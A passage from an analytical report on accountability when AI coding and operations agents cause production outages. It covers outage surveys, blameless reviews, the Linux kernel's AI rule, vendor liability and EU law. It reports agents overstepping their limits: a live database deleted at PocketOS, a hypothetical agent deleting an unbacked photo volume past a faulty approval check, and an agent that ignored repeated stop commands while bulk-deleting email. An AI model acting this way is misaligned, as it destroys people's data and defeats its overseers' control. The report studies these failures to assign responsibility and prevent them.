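Agents also get more opportunities to make the mistake. Suppose an agent at the online shop is half as likely as an engineer to choose a destructive action in any one change, but makes fifty times as many changes. It would cause 25 times as many deletions as the engineer. An access policy that was safe enough for ten engineers might therefore be unsafe for the same engineers with agents, even if the agents are more careful.

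These cases became public because an agent was involved, so they cannot show whether agents make destructive choices more often than people do. A company could measure this by copying a broken environment, giving the same fault and permissions to a group of engineers and to an agent, and counting how often each deletes something that would have been live in production. The test should include faults for which rebuilding is the right answer, since an agent that never deletes anything would also be a poor operator.

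### Surveys of AI-related outages

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81 per cent of surveyed engineering leaders had seen a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. The figure comes from Undo, which sells debugging software and benefits if managers worry about bugs. In July and August 2026, Undo surveyed 300 senior leaders at large American and British companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases.

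These respondents don't represent software companies in general. They reported what they remembered or believed about their organisations, and "linked to" can cover anything from an agent deleting a database to a faulty line of code that AI wrote. The article gives no figures for incidents without AI, so we can't compare the two.

The question also makes a high figure likely. If AI helps with a share $u$ of a company's changes and has no effect on their safety, and the company has $n$ unrelated incidents caused by changes, the chance that at least one of them followed an AI-assisted change is

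$$1 - (1-u)^n$$

If AI is involved in half of all changes but doesn't affect the risk of an outage, the chance that at least one of three incidents in six months involves AI is 87.5 per cent. A result of 81 per cent is therefore as compatible with AI causing no additional outages as with AI causing many.

A better measure compares the share of incidents that follow AI-assisted changes, $s$, with the share of all changes that are AI-assisted:

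$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{s/(1-s)}{u/(1-u)}$$

Suppose AI helps with 60 per cent of the shop's changes. If 60 per cent of its incidents follow those changes, the relative risk is 1, meaning an AI-assisted change is as likely to be followed by an incident as any other change. If 75 per cent do, an AI-assisted change is twice as likely to be followed by one. But engineers may use AI for easier or harder work than they do without it, so the shop should compare changes of similar size to similar systems.

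Amazon would need the same two shares to support its own position. It told The Register that it still hadn't seen compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools (*Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*). That could be true. AI's involvement in the outages could also be a coincidence, as Amazon claims, because developers who use AI every week will have used it before many incidents that it didn't cause. Outsiders can't check either claim without the figures.

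Some of Undo's other results are more informative about how people work, though they come from the same respondents. Leaders estimated that 35 per cent of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it, and that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Ninety-three per cent said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause. That fits the benchmark results on diagnosis, but it includes every company where this has happened at least once, so it doesn't show how often diagnoses were wrong.

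### Failures from routine changes

Systems of this size also fail when no agent is involved. The AWS outage of October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took down many customers' applications, including ChatGPT, so it did far more harm than the Cost Explorer failure two months later. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software.

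Two more failures followed within a week in November 2026. *When nobody checks the work* (Roda) describes how Microsoft's cloud office services went down worldwide for about a day on 12 November. Microsoft's preliminary explanation was that a network capacity upgrade had introduced a fault that had no effect until a later change exposed it. Microsoft said the outage was unrelated to AI agents, but it had not yet published its full report.

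The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departing flights for more than four hours. A contractor was replacing copper lines with fibre at a remote site when a router it was also replacing began to flood other routers with traffic. Three days before the outage, the FAA had extended an AI-powered planning system called SMART to the whole country. Officials did not link the outage to SMART, but the timing alone could easily have led people to count it as an AI failure.

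The FAA's backup communications ran on the same network as its main ones, so one bad change could affect both. PocketOS had the same weakness, since a single set of permissions gave access to both its database and its backups. In each case, a mistake became a long outage mainly because of an architecture decision made before anyone replaced the router or started the agent.

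## Who answers for the decision

After an agent deletes a live database, the engineer who started it, the colleague who set its permissions and the company that sells it can each blame one of the others. The agent can't take the blame for them, because it has no job to lose and no money to pay. Being accountable can mean having to explain the decision, repair its effects, accept discipline for it, or pay compensation under the law.

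### One outage with four answers

Suppose the online shop also sells mugs printed with customers' photos. One night its storage is almost full, and the engineer on call asks an agent to free some space. The shop has set the agent to ask before it deletes a storage volume, but a fault in the vendor's permission check lets it delete one without asking. The volume held the night's orders and several thousand family photos, and the shop had no backup of the photos. The shop can't take orders for four hours.

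| What "accountable" means | Who it could fall on | What that party has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the decision | The engineer on call | Describe what they asked for, what the agent reported and when they noticed the deletion |
| Repairing the effects | The team that runs the order system | Rebuild the lost orders from the bank's payment records and add the missing backup |
| Being disciplined | The employer | Pay a fine to the data protection authority for failing to protect customers' data |
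| Being liable in law | The agent's vendor | Compensate customers for photos that its faulty check let the agent destroy |

Small differences in the facts would change these obligations. If the engineer had switched off the approval requests to get back to bed sooner, the vendor would have a good defence, and the employer might discipline the engineer. If the team had asked for a photo backup in spring and a manager had refused the money, disciplining the engineer would punish the wrong person. In either case, the engineer would still have to give the explanation, since nobody else knows what they saw that night.

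### How engineering organisations assign responsibility

Engineering organisations mostly attach these obligations to roles. Many teams keep a list of code owners, the people responsible for particular files. GitHub can block a change until an owner of the affected files has approved it. If the change later causes a problem, colleagues expect the owner to explain and fix it. But code ownership only covers changes to the code. An agent that deletes a storage volume doesn't edit any file, so no code owner hears of it.

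During a serious outage, an incident commander decides what the responders try next and usually leaves the hands-on work to others. An AI agent with write access fits this arrangement only if the commander knows what it is doing and can suspend it.

An architecture decision record (ADR) can name the people who made a design choice. MADR, a common ADR template, has separate fields for decision-makers, people consulted and people informed. An agent that drafted the options fits best among the consulted. If the team lists the agent as the decision-maker, the record won't name anyone who can explain two years later why there is a network call between checkout and payments, and the vendor may have withdrawn the model by then.

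None of these roles determines who gets punished. Many software companies keep punishment out of the inquiry by holding blameless reviews, a practice John Allspaw described in 2012, when he worked at the online marketplace Etsy. Engineers who took part in an outage describe in detail what they did, what they observed and what they expected to happen, and the company promises not to punish them for it. Companies make this promise because an engineer who fears dismissal will leave out details that could prevent the next outage. Engineers still have to do the repair work, and a company can still discipline somebody who did damage on purpose.

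### What a blameless review should do with an agent

An agent has no career at risk, so a review could blame it without needing this protection. But a finding such as "the agent deleted the wrong volume" gives the team almost nothing to change, even if it is tempting because everyone in the room could agree on it. Before companies adopted blameless reviews, investigations used to stop at "human error" in much the same way.

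Reviewers learn more by investigating what caused the deletion. They can ask which instructions the agent had, what the storage tool reported about the volume, who last tested the permission check, and why the agent had access to the only copy of the photos. Most of these questions lead to a person, such as the colleague who set the permissions. That person needs the same protection as the engineer on call, or the reviewers won't get an answer.

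The agent's own account of its reasons is poor evidence, as the confession after the PocketOS deletion showed. The team has a better option that it doesn't have with people. It can put the agent back in the same situation, in a copy of the system, and count how often it makes the same choice. This takes more runs than one might expect. If the agent deletes the volume in 5 per cent of such situations, the chance that 20 replays show no deletion at all is

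$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

so a clean result would not clear it. A replay also requires the exact model version, the instructions and the tools' replies, which the shop must have been recording before the outage.

Many companies apparently keep no such trail. Huang reports that 28 per cent of organisations can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human "sponsor", but does not describe the method behind the figure. Without that link, the people organising a review may not know whom to invite.

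### The case for a named person

Most practitioners think that a human must always answer for what an agent does. van Heesch and colleagues report strong consensus on this in their focus group, but the participants had different obligations in mind. One insisted that the explanation should never be "the AI did it" and imagined standing up to explain why the change had gone to production. Another, speaking from a legal perspective, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish". Another comment was about who would have to "compensate for the damage".

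Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, found similar agreement in a larger group. They began with the published writing of four well-known programmers who had adopted coding agents early, and concluded that all four held themselves fully accountable however much they delegated. Their practices varied widely. Armin Ronacher reviews every line, while Peter Steinberger writes that "most code I don't read" and relies on knowing how the system fits together. Steinberger doesn't explicitly discuss responsibility in the quoted passages, so the researchers inferred his position from his attention to architecture.

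Researchers surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and kept 242 usable responses. Among those who use coding agents at least monthly, 90 per cent agreed that a developer whose agent writes defective code should be "just as accountable as if they had written the code themselves", as did 94 per cent of the rest. The sample came from the researchers' own networks and from LinkedIn groups, and 63 per cent of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the percentages can't be generalised to all developers. The answers from Germany and elsewhere were nearly identical, though, and the majority is so large that a better sample would probably show one too.

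The agreement is less informative than it looks, because the question didn't specify what being accountable involves or to whom the developer is accountable. It also covered only defective code, not actions in production, where a developer may have much less time to check. Of the agent users, 86 per cent agreed that a defect can be the tool's error, the human's or both, so most of them would hold the developer fully accountable even for a mistake the tool made. They also assigned the final judgement that a change is ready to ship mainly to the human (86 per cent), but writing and testing the code mainly to the agent (66 per cent). The person who answers for the release therefore often relies on evidence that the agent produced.

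The Linux kernel project has made the principle a written rule. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says AI agents must not add this line, because only humans can legally give that certification. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility" for it. An assistant that finds a bug must never send the report itself. The rule shipped with Linux 7.0, and It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* says it is meant to keep a human accountable for every change.

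In practice, this responsibility means explaining the contribution and repairing its faults. The project can mildly discipline contributors by ignoring their reports or refusing their changes. Users who lose money through a kernel bug can hardly claim it from the contributor, since the kernel's licence excludes warranties and liability as far as the law allows. This limited liability makes "full responsibility" bearable for a volunteer, and is one reason the rule doesn't transfer directly to a company that owes its customers a working service.

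Kernel developers have found it harder to agree on whether contributors must disclose AI use. The original policy required an "Assisted-by" line naming the model and its version. In July 2026 Jeff Layton proposed abolishing this requirement, arguing that not everyone complied, the line advertised AI companies, and nobody had a clear use for the information. Pinchart (2026) replied on the mailing list that other kernel guidelines still required disclosure. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a compromise by Christian Brauner that would shorten the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting such lines anyway. The current Linux kernel documentation on AI assistants has no section on the line but keeps the rule on responsibility.

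This makes sense if the only question is who answers for the decision, because the human is responsible whichever tool they used. It works less well for learning from mistakes, because a reviewer needs the model's name to check whether it keeps making the same error. In the discussion of Corbet's patch, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested recording what the model had done, for example "design, codegen, tests". For architecture, that would be more useful than a version number, because it would show whether a person chose the structure or accepted the agent's.

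### When blame falls on the nearest person

A rule that a named human always answers for the decision can protect everyone except that human. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs a crash to protect the driver, but here the person protects the reputation of the technical system. The nearest operator takes the blame, even though they may have had little control over what the system did.

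Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe where the trouble started but had kept the reactor running. News reports still blamed human error. Even the presidential commission, which identified systemic problems at the plant, wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a "minor incident".

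An engineer who approves an agent's repair based on the agent's summary is in a similar position to those operators. If the summary is wrong, the log will still show the engineer's name. Huang describes a case where the human had even less control. A researcher at Meta let an agent sort her email, and it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she ended the program by hand.

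Elish's argument rests on a few famous accidents that she chose because they fit, so it can't show how often people blame the wrong person. She also accepts that the operators' actions worsened the accident. The concept therefore doesn't excuse everyone involved with an agent when something broke. Somebody has to judge how much control each person had and when. An engineer the agent wakes at three in the morning has only a summary and a few minutes to decide, while the colleague who gave it permission to delete storage volumes may have had an afternoon to think about it.

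The two positions conflict less when the four obligations are considered separately. The engineer on call can reasonably be expected to explain what happened even if they had no control over it, because explaining takes only knowledge of the events. Discipline is fair only for a choice the person could have made differently with what they knew at the time. The survey by Ververs and colleagues can't show whether developers would accept this, because a respondent who agreed that developers are accountable may have been thinking of an awkward meeting or of losing their job.

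Responsibility also depends on how much the person handed over. Huang argues that an instruction is a licence, not a task, if nobody can specify its outcome. "Free some space" is close to a licence, because the agent decides what the shop can do without. "Delete log files older than 90 days" is a task, and an agent that deletes photos has clearly exceeded it. Whoever grants a licence should expect to answer for granting it, even if they could not have predicted what the agent would do.

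### Vendor liability or more staff

The focus group doubted that one person could answer for a large system run mostly by AI. One participant predicted that this "will not be accepted" and saw two alternatives. The company that supplies the AI could compensate for the damage, or the company that uses it could employ enough people to oversee the system properly.

Making the vendor pay would give it a stronger reason to repair faults, and it can repair a fault for all its customers at once. Van Heesch and colleagues compare the idea to liability for self-driving cars. But a carmaker controls the sensors and brakes as well as the software, whereas an agent's vendor doesn't choose the agent's permissions or make the shop's backups. If the vendor covered every loss, the shop would have less reason to be careful with either. It seems fairer to split the liability, so that the vendor pays when its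 own safeguard fails, as in the photo outage, and the shop pays when it has given the agent too much access.

The cost of employing enough people can be estimated. If agents propose $c$ changes a day, a careful review takes $t$ hours, and a person can review carefully for $h$ hours a day, the number of reviewers needed is

$$n = \frac{c \cdot t}{h}$$

With 300 changes a day, ten minutes for each and four hours of careful review per person, the shop would need 13 reviewers. If only 5 per cent of the changes are critical enough for a person to review, one reviewer can do the work in two and a half hours. Keeping one person on duty for incidents at all hours takes at least five people working ordinary hours, because a week has 168 hours. A small company can therefore realistically have enough staff only if it can reliably separate critical changes from the rest, but agents often make structural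 decisions inside changes that look routine.

The participants also liked to think of an agent as a subcontractor, whose work a company manages and checks. The comparison works for reviewing the agent's output but not for dealing with faulty work afterwards. A company can make a human subcontractor redo faulty work or sue for the loss, but whether it can do the same with an agent's vendor depends on the law and the contract.

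### Where EU law applies

European Union law deals with parts of this question, but none of the rules below was written specifically for coding or incident agents.

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, the provider must build such a system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That condition would prevent the worst kind of crumple zone, in which a person is named as overseer but has no means to oversee. These duties begin to apply in December 2027 at the earliest.

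Huang objects that Article 14 never specifies at what level oversight must operate. This is correct in that the article leaves open whether a person should check single commands or their combined result, though it does require oversight to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its context.

Most agents in this field fall outside these duties because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include writing software or repairing an online shop. The list does include safety components for operating critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's recitals describe these narrowly as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and property, such as fire alarm controls in a cloud data centre. An agent that rolls back a payment release probably isn't such a component. An agent that assesses whether the shop's customers are creditworthy enough to pay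 later would be a high-risk system.

Banks, insurers, payment institutions and other financial firms face stricter rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (Regulation 2022/2554), which has applied since January 2025. Article 5 makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for managing technology risk and requires its members to keep their knowledge up to date. The firm must record, test, assess and approve changes to its systems, and it must analyse the causes of any major incident that disrupts its core activities. It remains fully responsible for these obligations when it buys technology from outside, so a bank whose agent broke the payment system can't satisfy its supervisor by blaming the vendor. The regulation doesn't apply to the shop, but the shop's bank may well pass on some of its obligations through their contract.

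The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) comes closest to the vendor liability that the focus group discussed. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and the manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract. But only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes, or destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes.

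In the photo outage, customers who lost family pictures might have a claim against the vendor if they can show that the permission check was defective and caused the loss. They might also have a claim against the shop, since a company that develops software for its own use can count as a manufacturer. The shop would get nothing under the directive for its four hours of lost orders, because it is a company and lost revenue alone isn't covered damage.

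### What the contract leaves with the customer

The shop's claim against the vendor therefore depends mostly on their contract and on national law. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms bar either side from claiming lost profits, revenue or data, and cap other claims at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. They also leave the customer to judge whether the model's output suits its purpose, including where a human should review it. Such liability limits are common in business software contracts, though national law may restrict them and large customers can sometimes negotiate better ones.

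If the shop pays $2,000 a month for its agent under terms like these, it can recover at most $24,000. That is less than 5 per cent of the $500,000 that a wrong action cost in the earlier example, and most of that loss would be lost revenue and data, which the terms exclude. A shop that wants the vendor to pay when the permission check fails needs that promise in the contract before it gives the agent write access.
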